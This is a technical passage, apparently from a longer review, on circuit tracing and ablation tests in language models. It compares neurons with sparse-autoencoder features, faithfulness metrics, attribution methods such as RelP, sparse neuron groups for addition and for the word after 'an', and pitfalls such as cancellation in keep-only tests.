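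## Circuit tracing: how the unit and the attribution method change circuit size

A probe only shows what someone can read from a network, however carefully researchers split their data. Circuit tracing works backwards from the model's output to the units that produced it. Unlike an L1 penalty, it tends to err by making mechanisms look less sparse than they are, because an unsuitable unit or a noisy score can make a concentrated mechanism look widespread.

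### Faithfulness, completeness and circuit size

A circuit is a small part of a model's computation that accounts for some behaviour. Its nodes are units, such as neurons, and its edges are the influences of one unit on another. To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains. Let m(M) be the strength of the behaviour in the full model M, m(C) its strength when only the circuit C is intact, and m(∅) its strength when every node is ablated. Then

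faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

Completeness is the same fraction for the rest of the model, with the circuit itself ablated:

completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

Suppose a model's score for "are" after "The parents" is 4 points higher than its score for "is", and the difference is 0 with every node ablated. If the difference is 3 with only the circuit intact and 0.5 with only the circuit ablated, faithfulness is 0.75 and completeness is 0.125. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so lower completeness is better.

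A circuit's measured size depends on the faithfulness threshold and on how the nodes are ranked. Researchers rank nodes by attribution score, keep the top k, and plot faithfulness against k. If the top 100 nodes reach 0.80 and the top 1,000 reach 0.95, the circuit has 100 nodes at a threshold of 0.80 and 1,000 at a threshold of 0.95. If ten nodes would be enough to meet the threshold but the ranking puts one of them 3,000th, the curve may not reach the threshold until k is 3,000. The measured size is therefore an upper limit on the size of the smallest set that would pass the same test, and a large circuit is weak evidence that a behaviour is spread across many nodes.

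Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used such curves to compare neurons with the features of sparse autoencoders. For subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a very small language model, fewer than 100 features accounted for most of the behaviour, while about 1,500 neurons were needed for half of it. Marks and colleagues used "neuron" for any coordinate of a vector inside the model, and they read the MLP blocks after the down-projection, so the result is weaker evidence that neurons are the wrong unit than it seemed.

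### The comparison in Llama 3.1 8B

Arora and colleagues repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B with the same four kinds of sentence, and also tested neurons in the sense used here, read before the down-projection. In the simplest kind, the verb directly follows the subject ("The parents"). In the others, the verb is inside a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers"), after one ("The athlete that the managers like"), or after a prepositional phrase ("The secretaries near the cars"). Each sentence had a partner in which a noun was changed from singular to plural or the reverse.

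For each kind of sentence, the researchers calculated attribution scores on 300 pairs and tested the resulting circuits on 40 others. They measured the behaviour as the difference between the model's logits for the correct and incorrect verb forms. A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before converting the scores to probabilities. To ablate a node, they replaced its activation with its average over a dataset.

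They first ranked the nodes by integrated gradients, as Marks and colleagues had. With this ranking, using neurons instead of MLP output coordinates gave the hundredfold reduction mentioned earlier at similar faithfulness, but the circuits were still somewhat larger than those made of autoencoder features. Switching the attribution method to RelP closed this remaining gap in size, and about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

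### Why output coordinates can hide a neuron

In a toy example, an MLP block has two neurons and two output coordinates. Neuron A is +1 when the subject is singular and −1 when it is plural. Neuron B is +1 or −1 for unrelated reasons. A's column of W_down is (0.71, 0.71) and B's is (0.71, −0.71), so the output coordinates are p = 0.71(A + B) and q = 0.71(A − B). Later layers recover A by computing 0.71(p + q) and use it to determine whether the verb is singular or plural.

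If we count neurons, A alone gives a faithfulness of 1, but if we count output coordinates, we have to keep both p and q. If we keep p intact and set q to its average of zero, later layers calculate (A + B)/2 instead of A. For a singular subject, this is 1 when B is +1 and 0 when B is −1, so only half of the signal remains on average. If we rotated the output so that the columns became (1, 0) and (0, 1), and undid the rotation in the later layers, the model would compute the same thing, but one output coordinate would be enough.

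The effect grows with the number of dimensions. The MLP output in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 coordinates. If a neuron's column points in a random direction and later layers read exactly that direction, the largest 500 or so coordinates carry half the neuron's signal, and the largest 1,800 or so carry 90%.

However, algebra alone does not guarantee that neurons give the smaller circuit. If the verb in the example depended on p instead of A, one output coordinate would be enough, while the neuron circuit would need both A and B. The hundredfold difference is therefore evidence about the model. Arora and colleagues suggest that it arises because the neurons form a privileged basis.

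The choice of unit also changed where in the model the behaviour seemed to be located. The highest-scoring output coordinates were concentrated in the last two layers, while the highest-scoring neurons were spread more evenly across layers.

### Integrated gradients

Arora and colleagues treat the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes. "The secretaries near the cars" has six positions, including the start marker, so ablating each of Llama 3.1 8B's 458,752 neurons separately at every position would take about 2.75 million runs.

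Attribution patching, the estimate that takes the least compute, multiplies the change in a neuron's activation between the two sentences by the gradient of m. This works well only if m changes in proportion to the activation. Suppose m rises by 1 as a neuron's activation goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. The activation is 4 on the original sentence and 0 on its partner. Replacing 4 with 0 would lower m by 1, but the gradient at 4 is zero, so the neuron gets a score of zero.

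Integrated gradients averages the gradient over several points between the two activations. If v and v′ are the activations on the original sentence and its partner, and Δv = v − v′, the score is

Δv · (1/n) Σ ∂m/∂v, with the gradient taken at v′ + (i/n)Δv for i = 1 to n.

With ten steps, the method evaluates the example's gradient at 0.4, 0.8 and so on up to 4. The gradient is 1 at the first two points and 0 at the other eight, so the average is 0.2 and the score is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, close to the true effect of 1.

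Gradients can be much more erratic in a deep model, because a neuron's effect passes through many later layers, each with nonlinear functions and a normalisation step that divides by the size of the whole vector. Two nearby activations can have very different gradients, so an average of ten gradients may be far from the true average. More steps would help, but each needs another backward pass through the model.

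Arora and colleagues list three ways to apply integrated gradients to neurons, and these can give different scores. One, conductance, moves the input gradually from one sentence to the other and weights the gradient at each step by the change in the neuron's activation at that step. Another averages the gradients and multiplies the result by the total change in activation. If a neuron makes its whole change in the first tenth of the path, where the gradient is 1, and the gradient is 0 afterwards, conductance gives the full change as the score and the second method gives a tenth of it. The third, which is the formula above, changes the neuron's activation and keeps the input fixed.

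### RelP

RelP (relevance patching) uses a single gradient but changes how it is calculated. The model runs normally on the input, but in the backward pass RelP replaces the model's nonlinear operations with simpler ones that give the same values on that input.

| Operation | Treatment in the backward pass |
|---|---|
| Normalisation, which divides a vector by its size | Hold the divisor constant |
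| SiLU, which multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1 | Hold that number constant |
| Attention, which takes a weighted average over tokens | Hold the weights constant |
| The product of the two projections in a gated MLP block | Halve the gradient |

The score is then Δv · ∂m_R/∂v, where m_R is the behaviour calculated through this replacement model.

RelP's rule for SiLU removes one source of error. At an input of −1.28, SiLU outputs −0.28, so setting the input to zero would change the output by 0.28. The gradient there is almost exactly zero, so multiplying it by the input gives an estimated contribution of almost zero. RelP replaces the gradient with 0.22, the factor by which SiLU multiplies its input at this point, and gets the correct contribution of −1.28 × 0.22 = −0.28.

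The last rule prevents double counting. If the two projections are 3 and 2, their product is 6. Multiplying each projection by its gradient gives 3 × 2 and 2 × 3, which add up to 12, twice the product. Without the rule, this doubling would repeat at every gated block, so a path through five of them would count 32 times as much as it should.

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, compared such estimates with the effects of actually replacing activations. They used 100 pairs of sentences in which a model has to name the indirect object. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the true effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs. Integrated gradients is more accurate than attribution patching, so these figures do not apply to it. On Pythia-70M, RelP and ten-step integrated gradients were about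 equally good for autoencoder features, and RelP was somewhat better for neurons.

Even with RelP, about 1,500 of Pythia's neurons, as Marks and colleagues defined them, were needed to explain half of the behaviour. Improving the attribution method without changing the unit therefore left most of the gap between neurons and features. This is consistent with the unit mattering more than the attribution method, although the counts for Pythia-70M and Llama 3.1 8B are not directly comparable because Pythia-70M is much smaller.

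RelP also holds attention weights constant, so it does not count a neuron's effect on which tokens later attention heads attend to. Arora and colleagues tested their circuits in the original model, so if neurons with this effect were important for agreement, leaving them out should have lowered faithfulness. The omission apparently did not matter much on these sentences.

RelP isn't clearly better for every kind of unit, either. Arora and colleagues also tested it on a benchmark whose units are whole attention heads and MLP blocks. The benchmark measures how far faithfulness is from 1, averaged over circuits of all sizes. RelP's average distance over five tasks was 0.08, the same as for a version of attribution patching that uses one ordinary gradient.

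### Other data, ablations and models

Researchers who study hallucination usually have no pairs of sentences that differ in one word, so Arora and colleagues repeated the ranking with only the original sentences. They measured each activation's change from zero instead of from its value on the partner sentence. Neurons again gave much smaller circuits than MLP outputs, and RelP again did better than integrated gradients. Both findings also held when they set ablated nodes to zero instead of to their averages. But the sentences still came from the same templates, and the test still compared two known verb forms, so these results do not show that the method works on ordinary text.

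In Gemma 2 2B, circuits made of neurons were again about a hundred times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs. The reduction was also large in Gemma 2 9B, though the paper gives no figure. It describes neurons as competitive with autoencoder features in both models.

A small set of neurons can still have many connections. Arora and colleagues took the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and removed edges between them. They had to keep about 100,000 edges, an average of 100 per neuron, to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%. They call this 10% of the candidate edges, but it would be 20% of the 500,000 maximum they give.

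They also tested 50 questions that were not about grammar, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For that question, 257 neurons passed their cut-off after they had excluded 12 by hand. They selected 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as neurons related to Texas and neurons that promote the names of capitals. Changing a group's activations altered the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Scaling a single neuron in layer 23 made the model answer with the state instead of its capital on most of the 50 questions. This is good evidence that individual neurons can have large and recognisable effects, but the hand-picked groups are much weaker evidence that 23 neurons are enough to answer the question.

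### What the count of 200 includes

The 200 neurons are actually 200 pairs of a neuron and a token position, so there may be fewer distinct neurons. For example, in a 500-node circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", neuron 12056 in layer 19 appears at the subject, the preposition and the final noun. The circuit also keeps each neuron only at its listed positions, so the same list may not work for switching neurons on or off throughout a text.

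The comparison with autoencoders is probably biased in their favour. Both studies counted the part of the activations that an autoencoder fails to reconstruct as a single node, although this error is a vector with as many entries as the layer's output. In the study by Marks and colleagues, the error accounted for 1–15% of the variance in the activations, and removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. If an autoencoder needs these nodes to match 200 neurons, its circuit is less sparse than the number of nodes suggests.

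Some of the learned features may also be neurons in another form. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined autoencoders with 262,144 features, trained on the MLP output of one layer of Gemma 3 4B. About 4.4% of the features closely matched the output direction of a single neuron, and these made up 19.2% of all feature activations. In a second autoencoder trained from a different random starting point, 83.4% of the neuron-like features appeared again, compared with 1.2% of the others. This supports treating neurons as real units of the model, because the autoencoders had access only to the layer's output, not to its separate neurons.

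The faithfulness score measures whether a circuit preserves the logit difference, which is narrower than whether it performs the task. Arora and colleagues also ranked the neurons by their effect on this difference. Testing on held-out sentences protects against chance patterns in the training sentences, but it cannot reveal a failure that the logit difference does not measure. Suppose that after "The parents", the full model gives "are" a logit of 12 and "is" a logit of 8, while the circuit gives them 3 and −1 and gives "the" a logit of 9. The difference is still 4, so the circuit's faithfulness is 1, but its most likely next word is "the".

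Grammatical agreement is also a favourable case because it has two possible answers, a clear rule and test sentences in which each word has the same role from one sentence to the next. Averaging scores over sentences therefore does little harm. None of this holds for hallucination, and we cannot infer from the results how many neurons cause a false answer.

### How the ablation method changes faithfulness

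Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed how much faithfulness depends on the details of the test. They re-examined a well-known circuit of GPT-2 attention heads, described by Kevin Wang and colleagues in 2023. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the circuit is supposed to produce "Mary". In the original test, it recovered 87% of the logit difference.

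Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit in several ways. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised its faithfulness score considerably. Replacing activations with those from another sentence instead of an average lowered the score, as did ablating every token position instead of only those outside the circuit's specification. Some combinations of these choices gave scores above 100%, and others gave scores below 0%.

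The faithfulness score even depended on the order of averaging. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two sentences, and the circuit has 2 on both. Dividing the average differences gives 2/2.5, or 80%. Calculating the percentage for each sentence first gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. The second method also gave higher scores for the GPT-2 circuit, and the scores varied widely between sentences. Average faithfulness can therefore be close to 100% when the circuit's logit difference is too small on some sentences and too large on others.

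Part of this sensitivity arises because different ablations test different tasks. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so its mechanism was known. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens. Under zero ablation, this connection belongs to the circuit, because setting it to zero breaks the model. It does not belong if the ablation instead replaces its activation with one from another input of the same length, because the positions are the same and nothing changes. Three automatic methods for finding circuits seemed to make mistakes when the researchers judged them against the zero-ablation circuit, but all three were perfect when judged against the circuit for the kind of ablation they used.

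The same reasoning applies to subject–verb agreement. When ablated neurons are held at their average activations, they can still supply information common to all the sentences, such as the fact that a verb comes next. In that setting, the 200 neurons are enough to choose between singular and plural, which is a smaller task than producing the verb without that information.

The choice of baseline can also inflate a faithfulness score. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) measured faithfulness with all attention heads and all neurons in the first 16 layers intact, but ablated these too when calculating m(∅). Suppose the full model scores 10, the fully ablated model scores 0, and the intact parts alone score 4. An empty circuit would then have a faithfulness of 0.4. Arora and colleagues avoided this by defining m(∅) as the score after ablating only the nodes from which they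 chose the circuit.

Later studies suggest that the type of ablation matters less when researchers remove a circuit than when they keep only the circuit. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) removed sets of neurons from five models on six tasks. In their main setting, the drops in accuracy under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.80 to 0.86, and their overall conclusions did not change. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), removing a group of attention heads had the same effect on accuracy under three types of ablation. Keeping only the circuit means replacing nearly everything else, so the replacement values affect the result much more. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), which tested attention heads both ways, faithfulness varied more under zero ablation than under mean ablation.

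Mean ablation may be too lenient a test of circuits. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) used it, but found in early experiments that one part of causal scrubbing, a stricter test, was much harder to pass. Causal scrubbing replaces activations with values from varied inputs instead of a single average. A circuit that needs 200 neurons under mean ablation might need more under causal scrubbing.

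### Small circuits with different neurons

Li and Subramani also compared circuits from RelP with circuits from a version of integrated gradients. They selected the top 10% of neurons for each of 1,000 examples per task, and the task's circuit included the neurons selected for at least half the examples. For the same task, the two methods' circuits had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.16, which is far above chance but means that most of the neurons in a task's circuit depended on the attribution method.

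The neurons also varied from one example to the next. At the median, the task's circuit made up 3.9% of an example's own circuit with integrated gradients and 4.5% with RelP. Part of this variation may come from the generous cut-off of 10% of neurons, which is between 23,000 and 35,000 in these models, more than a hundred times the 200 in the agreement circuit. The order of neurons so far down the ranking is probably mostly noise. Removing the neurons that did recur lowered accuracy on their task by 27 to 29 percentage points more than removing the neurons of other tasks did.

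Li and Subramani found that in Gemma 2 2B, circuits made of autoencoder features were only slightly more consistent across examples than circuits made of neurons.

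## Ablation tests: necessity, sufficiency and redundancy

A set of neurons is causally necessary for a behaviour if removing the set breaks the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when only the set remains. The completeness and faithfulness scores for circuits measure these two properties on a scale.

The two tests can give different answers for the same neuron. The table shows the results for neuron A in a model where only neurons A and B can affect the behaviour.

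| The behaviour needs | Remove A | Keep only A |
|---|---|---|
| A | Fails | Works |
| Both A and B | Fails | Fails |
| Either A or B | Works | Works |
| B | Works | Fails |

When either neuron A or neuron B is enough to produce the behaviour, the network is redundant, and A is sufficient without being necessary. A researcher who removes one neuron at a time would see no effect from removing A or B and might conclude that the behaviour is spread over the whole network, although it depends on only two neurons. To find them, the researcher has to remove both together.

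A keep-only test has the opposite weakness. It can succeed with A alone without revealing B, so it cannot show that the behaviour is localised only in A. Removing a whole group is more informative here. If the behaviour fails when only A and B are removed, the rest of the network does not contain a full substitute for the pair.

Removing a neuron can also break a behaviour because the model uses that neuron for everything it does, so a random-neuron control is not enough on its own. Ideally, researchers also measure the damage to other behaviours.

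### Twenty-eight neurons for addition

One of the best cases for causal sparsity comes from arithmetic. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What is six months after August?" in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. They found that the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It doesn't move six steps around a circle, even though it represents the months as points on one. It uses the same addition mechanism for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

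To locate this mechanism, they searched for a few directions in the residual stream that hold one input to the sum. If the search succeeds, copying the activations along these directions from one prompt to another changes that input in the second prompt's sum. For example, copying the month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer December. At the last token, copying worked more than 95% of the time just before the MLP block in layer 18. Just after that block, the success rate for months fell by about 80 percentage points, which suggests that the block had combined the two inputs.

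The researchers then found directions that hold the answer. For each neuron, they divided the length of the part of its output column that lay along these directions by the length of the whole column. They kept neurons with a ratio above 0.4, a cut-off they chose by eye. This gave 28 neurons for addition (0.2% of the layer), 16 for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All but one of the neurons for months, weekdays and hours were among the 28 for addition.

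The table shows the model's accuracy in per cent when the researchers zeroed either the 28 neurons or the other neurons in layer 18. For weekdays, months and hours, the numbers to be added stay within one cycle.

| Task | No change | Only the 28 kept | The 28 zeroed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8 | 89.8 | 40.8 | 14.3 |
| Months | 81.3 | 77.8 | 36.8 | 8.3 |
| Hours | 93.1 | 80.6 | 50.7 | 4.2 |
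| Addition | 94.6 | 86.4 | 24.1 | 0.5 |

The other 14,308 neurons in the layer are a demanding control. Zeroing all of them lowered performance on addition by 8 percentage points, whereas zeroing the 28 lowered it by 70. The evidence is also stronger because the researchers selected the 28 by their output weights, not by their results in this test.

Each of the 28 neurons responds periodically to the sum, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. A neuron with a period of 10, for example, responds in the same way to 4, 14 and 24. Two neurons distinguish odd sums from even ones, and zeroing only these two moved probability from the right answer to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity. Someone who knew the two neurons' activations could have predicted this error. Neurons with different periods therefore do different parts of the computation rather than duplicating each other.

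The keep-only test left the attention blocks and the MLP blocks in the other 31 layers intact, so it shows that these 28 neurons do most of what layer 18 contributes to addition, not that they can do addition alone. Accuracy stayed well above chance without them, so something else in the model can do part of the addition. The cut-off probably also excluded some relevant neurons, because most of the extra errors on addition came from sums of two large numbers, for which neurons with long periods matter most.

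The neurons also mattered for most rewordings of the questions, but they were not always sufficient. When Feucht and colleagues asked about the time of a flight, the unmodified model's accuracy was 39.5%. It fell to 20.3% when they kept only the 28 neurons and ablated the rest of layer 18, and to 23.0% when they zeroed the 28. Other neurons in the layer must have been important for that wording.

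### Searching for groups without choosing a behaviour

Feucht and colleagues started from a task chosen in advance. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) instead searched the same model for groups of neurons that recur across ordinary text, then asked what each group does.

They used ten million prompts, half from educational web pages and a quarter each from Wikipedia and mathematical texts. They added about 500,000 more, chosen to cover behaviours such as answering quiz questions. For each prompt, they took the model's most probable next token and scored every neuron at the last position by the absolute value of its activation times the gradient of that token's log probability. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers, or 150 neurons per prompt.

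Next the researchers built a graph connecting neurons that often appear together in these lists. Raw counts would favour neurons that appear often, so they compared each count with the number expected from the two neurons' separate frequencies. Suppose two neurons are each listed for 1% of ten million prompts. By chance, they would appear together about 1,000 times, with a standard deviation of about 32. The researchers required a count at least eight standard deviations above the expected number, or about 1,250 joint appearances in this example.

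A standard algorithm then divided the graph into communities, which are groups with unusually strong connections among their members. The researchers pooled the results from six resolution settings, which control how finely the algorithm divides the graph. They kept communities of up to 128 neurons and set aside 17 "always on" neurons, which were on the lists for more than 20% of prompts.

Finally, they tested the communities on ten million new prompts. They measured each intervention by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

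D = Σ p log(p/q),

where p is the model's original probability for each possible next token and q is its probability after the intervention. D is 0 if nothing changes. If the model was originally certain of one token, a divergence of 0.2 means that the token's probability fell to 0.82, and a divergence of 0.7 means that it fell to about 0.50.

A community explains a prompt within some set of layers if it passes three tests, all at the last token.

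| Test | What the researchers zero in those layers | Required divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Community necessity | The community | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | Everything except the community and the always-on neurons | At most 0.2 |
| Layer necessity | Everything except the always-on neurons | At least 0.7 |

The layer test rules out trivial evidence of sufficiency. If the chosen layers hardly affected the prediction, the model would still perform well with all their neurons zeroed, so any community of neurons would seem sufficient.

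### Six neurons for the word after "an"

One community makes the model continue "an" with a word that begins with a vowel. For instance, the model's top prediction after "Diagnostic services play an" is "essential", but it changes to "crucial" without the community. The full community passed the tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which ended in "an".

Shilov and colleagues then tested six of the community's neurons, each in a different layer, on 8,000 prompts that ended in "an", whether or not the community had passed on them. Zeroing these six gave a median divergence of 4.99, while zeroing six random neurons changed most predictions very little. Keeping only the six plus four always-on neurons, out of 86,016 in those layers, gave a median divergence of 0.053. The six are therefore necessary and very nearly sufficient for those layers' contribution on most of these prompts.

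Zeroing everything in the six layers except the always-on neurons gave a median divergence of 3.15, less than zeroing the six alone. So the other neurons affect the prediction when the six are missing, and seem to make it worse, but they hardly matter when the six are present.

To see how the six neurons work together, the researchers tested all 64 subsets of them, keeping the neurons in each subset and zeroing every other neuron in the six layers except the always-on ones. They used 100 prompts on which the group had passed the tests. The table gives the average divergence for some of these subsets, with the three most important neurons labelled by layer.

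| Neurons kept | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Layers 14 and 5 | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 | About 0.2 |
| Layer 14 alone | 0.68 |
| All except layers 14 and 5 | 0.65 |
| All except layers 14, 5 and 12 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

Removing one neuron at a time would make all six look unimportant, even the one in layer 14, which recovers most of the effect on its own. The researchers call this pattern "redundant voting". It also means that fewer than six neurons can be enough. On these prompts, the neurons in layers 14 and 5 recover almost as much of the effect as all six, and those in layers 5 and 12 recover a little less. The behaviour is extremely sparse, but it can't be traced to one unique neuron or pair in the group.

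Other communities have much less redundancy. Shilov and colleagues found seven neurons that help the model copy a name from earlier in the text, such as a file name. Removing one of them, in layer 23, raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Without such tests of subsets, a group's size does not show how many of its neurons are redundant.

### How to read a coverage of 10.3%

For 10.3% of the new prompts, at least one community passed all three tests in at least one layer. The share fell to 8.7% when a single community had to pass in at least four layers together, and to 3.3% when it had to pass in at least twelve.

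Some of these successes would occur by chance, because the search gives each community many opportunities. The researchers tested every run of consecutive entries in a community's list of layers. A community with neurons in 15 layers has 120 such runs, and it counts as explaining a prompt if it passes on any of them. The model also had thousands of communities that could pass.

To measure the effect of this search, Shilov and colleagues randomly swapped neurons between communities within each layer, keeping each community's size and layers the same. In a separate run with one million prompts for discovery, the shuffled communities explained 2.9% of prompts and the real ones 9.9%. Both went through the same search, so the search alone cannot account for the difference. This baseline counts explanations of one layer or more, so it does not show how many of the twelve-layer explanations would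 arise by chance.

Several other choices affect the percentage:

- The limit of 128 neurons per community is generous. With at most 16 neurons, coverage of at least one layer was 6.7%, and coverage of at least eight layers was 2.5%.
- The sufficiency test keeps the always-on neurons but does not count them, so the six neurons for "an" are really ten. This is reasonable if the question is what makes this behaviour different from others, since the always-on neurons alone fail the layer test.
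- The researchers intervened only at the last token. MLP blocks at earlier tokens worked normally, and attention could still bring their results to the last position.
- They left all the layers outside the chosen set intact. In the case of "an", this means the MLP blocks in 26 of the 32 layers.
- The best single resolution covered 5.7% of prompts, so pooling six of them nearly doubled the coverage. The researchers found the best six on the same prompts they used to measure coverage, but a search on the training prompts selected the same six.

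The scoring method mattered even more. When Shilov and colleagues ranked neurons by activation alone, without gradients, coverage was between 2.5% and 2.7%, slightly below that of the shuffled communities. Those rankings alone would have provided almost no evidence of sparse groups.

One of them multiplied a neuron's activation by the length of its output column, which gives the same ranking within a layer as the CETT score from the hallucination study. This measure covered 2.7% of prompts, so a high CETT score alone appears to be a poor guide to which neurons affect the next token. This does not refute the hallucination result, because Gao and colleagues used CETT as input to a probe and selected neurons using the labels.

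To check the gradient-based score, the researchers tested whether it also ranked highly the neurons that Feucht and colleagues had found by a completely different method. The 40 highest-scoring neurons in layer 18 included 17 of the 28 addition neurons and 14 of the 15 weekday neurons. A random set of 40 would usually include none. The two methods therefore identify many of the same neurons, although the gradient-based score missed 11 of the addition neurons.

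The remaining 89.7% of prompts are not evidence of computations that need many neurons, because the method would miss a small group whose neurons act at different token positions, or one that appears too rarely in the data. It also assigns each neuron to only one community at each resolution, which can split up a group whose neurons have other roles.

The behaviours the method found are mostly narrow and common. A language model sorted the communities from one resolution into classes. Of the prompts these communities explained, common phrases such as "each other" accounted for 31.3%, grammar for 15.3%, and retrieval and computation, which includes recalling facts, for only 2.9%. The classes are approximate, and the method finds frequent behaviours more easily, but these results give little support to the idea that factual errors depend on similarly small groups.

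### Ablations that cancel each other

A keep-only test zeroes nearly everything outside the chosen set, and the effects of those ablations can cancel. Suppose neuron A raises the score of the correct answer by 4, B raises it by 6 and C lowers it by 6. The total is 4 with all three neurons and also with A alone, so A seems sufficient and B and C seem irrelevant, even though removing only B would change the total to −2 and removing only C would change it to 10. If B and C cancel only on the tested prompts, a circuit that leaves them out will fail on others.

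A search can easily find such combinations in a large network. There are about eight trillion ways to choose five neurons from 1,000, so for almost any total on a given prompt, some set of five will produce it. It is harder to find a set that gives the right total on thousands of varied prompts, but an algorithm that optimises the choice directly may still succeed on a narrow task.

This problem has come up with a pruning method from OpenAI. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes small models, trained on Python code, in which most weights are exactly zero. In the sparsest, about one in 1,000 is non-zero. The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm learned which nodes to keep by minimising task error and circuit size together. The nodes included neurons, attention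 head channels, and places where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream.

Circuits in a weight-sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits with the same error in an ordinary model of similar ability. The circuit for closing strings had 12 nodes and 9 edges. Ablating a circuit's nodes severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuits passed a necessity test as well as the sufficiency test they had been optimised for.

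A later replication mostly confirmed that weight-sparse models have smaller circuits, but also found that the pruning method can produce misleading ones. In one experiment, the researcher pruned a model for a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. The original model would not be expected to do this, yet a circuit of about 30 nodes did it with over 95% accuracy. The sensible version of the task, predicting "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. The difference in size suggests that a real mechanism is easier to extract than a spurious one, but a small circuit that performs a task does not prove that the full model performs it the same way.

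In another experiment, the correct pronoun matched the first of two names. The pruning data contained only sentences with one male and one female name, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. In the replication, 77 of 100 pruning runs reached the required accuracy on those sentences. When both names had the same gender, many of the resulting circuits almost always failed, while the full model was right about 81% of the time. These circuits therefore used a shortcut that the full model could not have been relying on.

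Normalisation causes part of the problem. Suppose ten neurons each add 1 towards the correct answer and the whole vector has a size of 20, so the normalised signal is 10/20, or 0.5. If pruning keeps only one of the ten but shrinks the vector to a size of 2, the signal is still 0.5, so one neuron seems to have the same effect as all ten. When the replication held the divisors at their original values, the circuits became much larger, and in one of two models they generalised worse.

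The replication mainly used zero ablation, which gave smaller circuits than the mean ablation in the original study, so the OpenAI circuits may be more faithful than these results suggest. Those circuits also led to at least one successful prediction about an unpruned model. The circuit for counting nested brackets averages a signal over the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal. When the OpenAI researchers gave the unpruned model longer lists, it began to close them incorrectly.

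### Which keep-only results are at risk?

A proposed remedy for cancellation is to ablate random subsets of the neurons outside the circuit instead of all of them. In the example with A, B and C, if we keep A and zero each of the others with probability one half, half the time we remove exactly one of B and C, and the total changes by 6. A circuit that contains everything relevant would pass whichever subset we removed. A stricter version lets an adversary choose the subset that does the most damage. The adversary must choose one subset for a whole batch of prompts, because otherwise it could break even a good circuit by exploiting noise on single prompts.

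The objection is most serious for methods that optimise a circuit's score on the keep-only test, as the OpenAI method does. Arora and colleagues instead ranked neurons by attribution score and tested the resulting circuit on held-out sentences. This makes accidental cancellation less likely, but their sentences came from a few templates, so the ablated neurons could still cancel in the same way on all of them.

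Shilov and colleagues formed their communities without using ablation results. But they chose among communities and sets of layers afterwards, and the shuffled communities show how often that choice succeeds with the wrong groups. For "an", they also tested a fixed set of six neurons on 8,000 prompts with varied wording. An accidental cancellation would have to recur on most of these prompts.

The test for "an" zeroed about 86,000 neurons at once. Zeroing only the six neurons gave a different result from zeroing the whole layers, so the other neurons in those layers are not inert. A useful follow-up would keep the six and zero random halves of the rest. If the divergence stayed near 0.05, the others would be irrelevant to the prediction, but if it often rose, they would have been cancelling each other out.

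One could run the same test on the addition neurons. Feucht and colleagues zeroed 14,308 neurons together, and some of these clearly have an effect. For months more than a year ahead, accuracy rose from 64.9% to 70.8% when only the 28 neurons remained in the layer, so the others together had been lowering accuracy. Still, cancellation alone seems unlikely to explain why the same 28 neurons work on four tasks, or why they respond periodically to the sum.

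Cancellation is a much smaller problem for necessity tests that remove only a few neurons, because nearly all of the model stays intact. The large effects of removing the six neurons for "an" and the 28 for addition do not depend on how we resolve this objection, which mainly affects the claim that the other neurons do not matter.

### When an edit works but its meaning is disputed

Even a reliable causal effect does not establish what a set of neurons represents. Dai and colleagues gave BERT sentences with a missing fact and used attribution to find "knowledge neurons", which contributed strongly to the correct answer. Suppressing these neurons made the answer less probable, and amplifying them made it more probable. These results seemed to show where the model stores the fact.

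Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) disputed that interpretation in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*. They found that the same editing methods could change grammatical choices, such as whether a noun agrees with the word before it. Edited facts also often failed to carry over to synonyms or to the same relation in reverse, although someone who knows a fact should be able to use it in these ways. They concluded that the neurons hold patterns that affect which words the model produces, and that calling them stored knowledge is at best an oversimplification.

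The edits worked, so the neurons do have an effect, and the dispute is about localisation. The compliance results for the hallucination neurons leave a similar question open.

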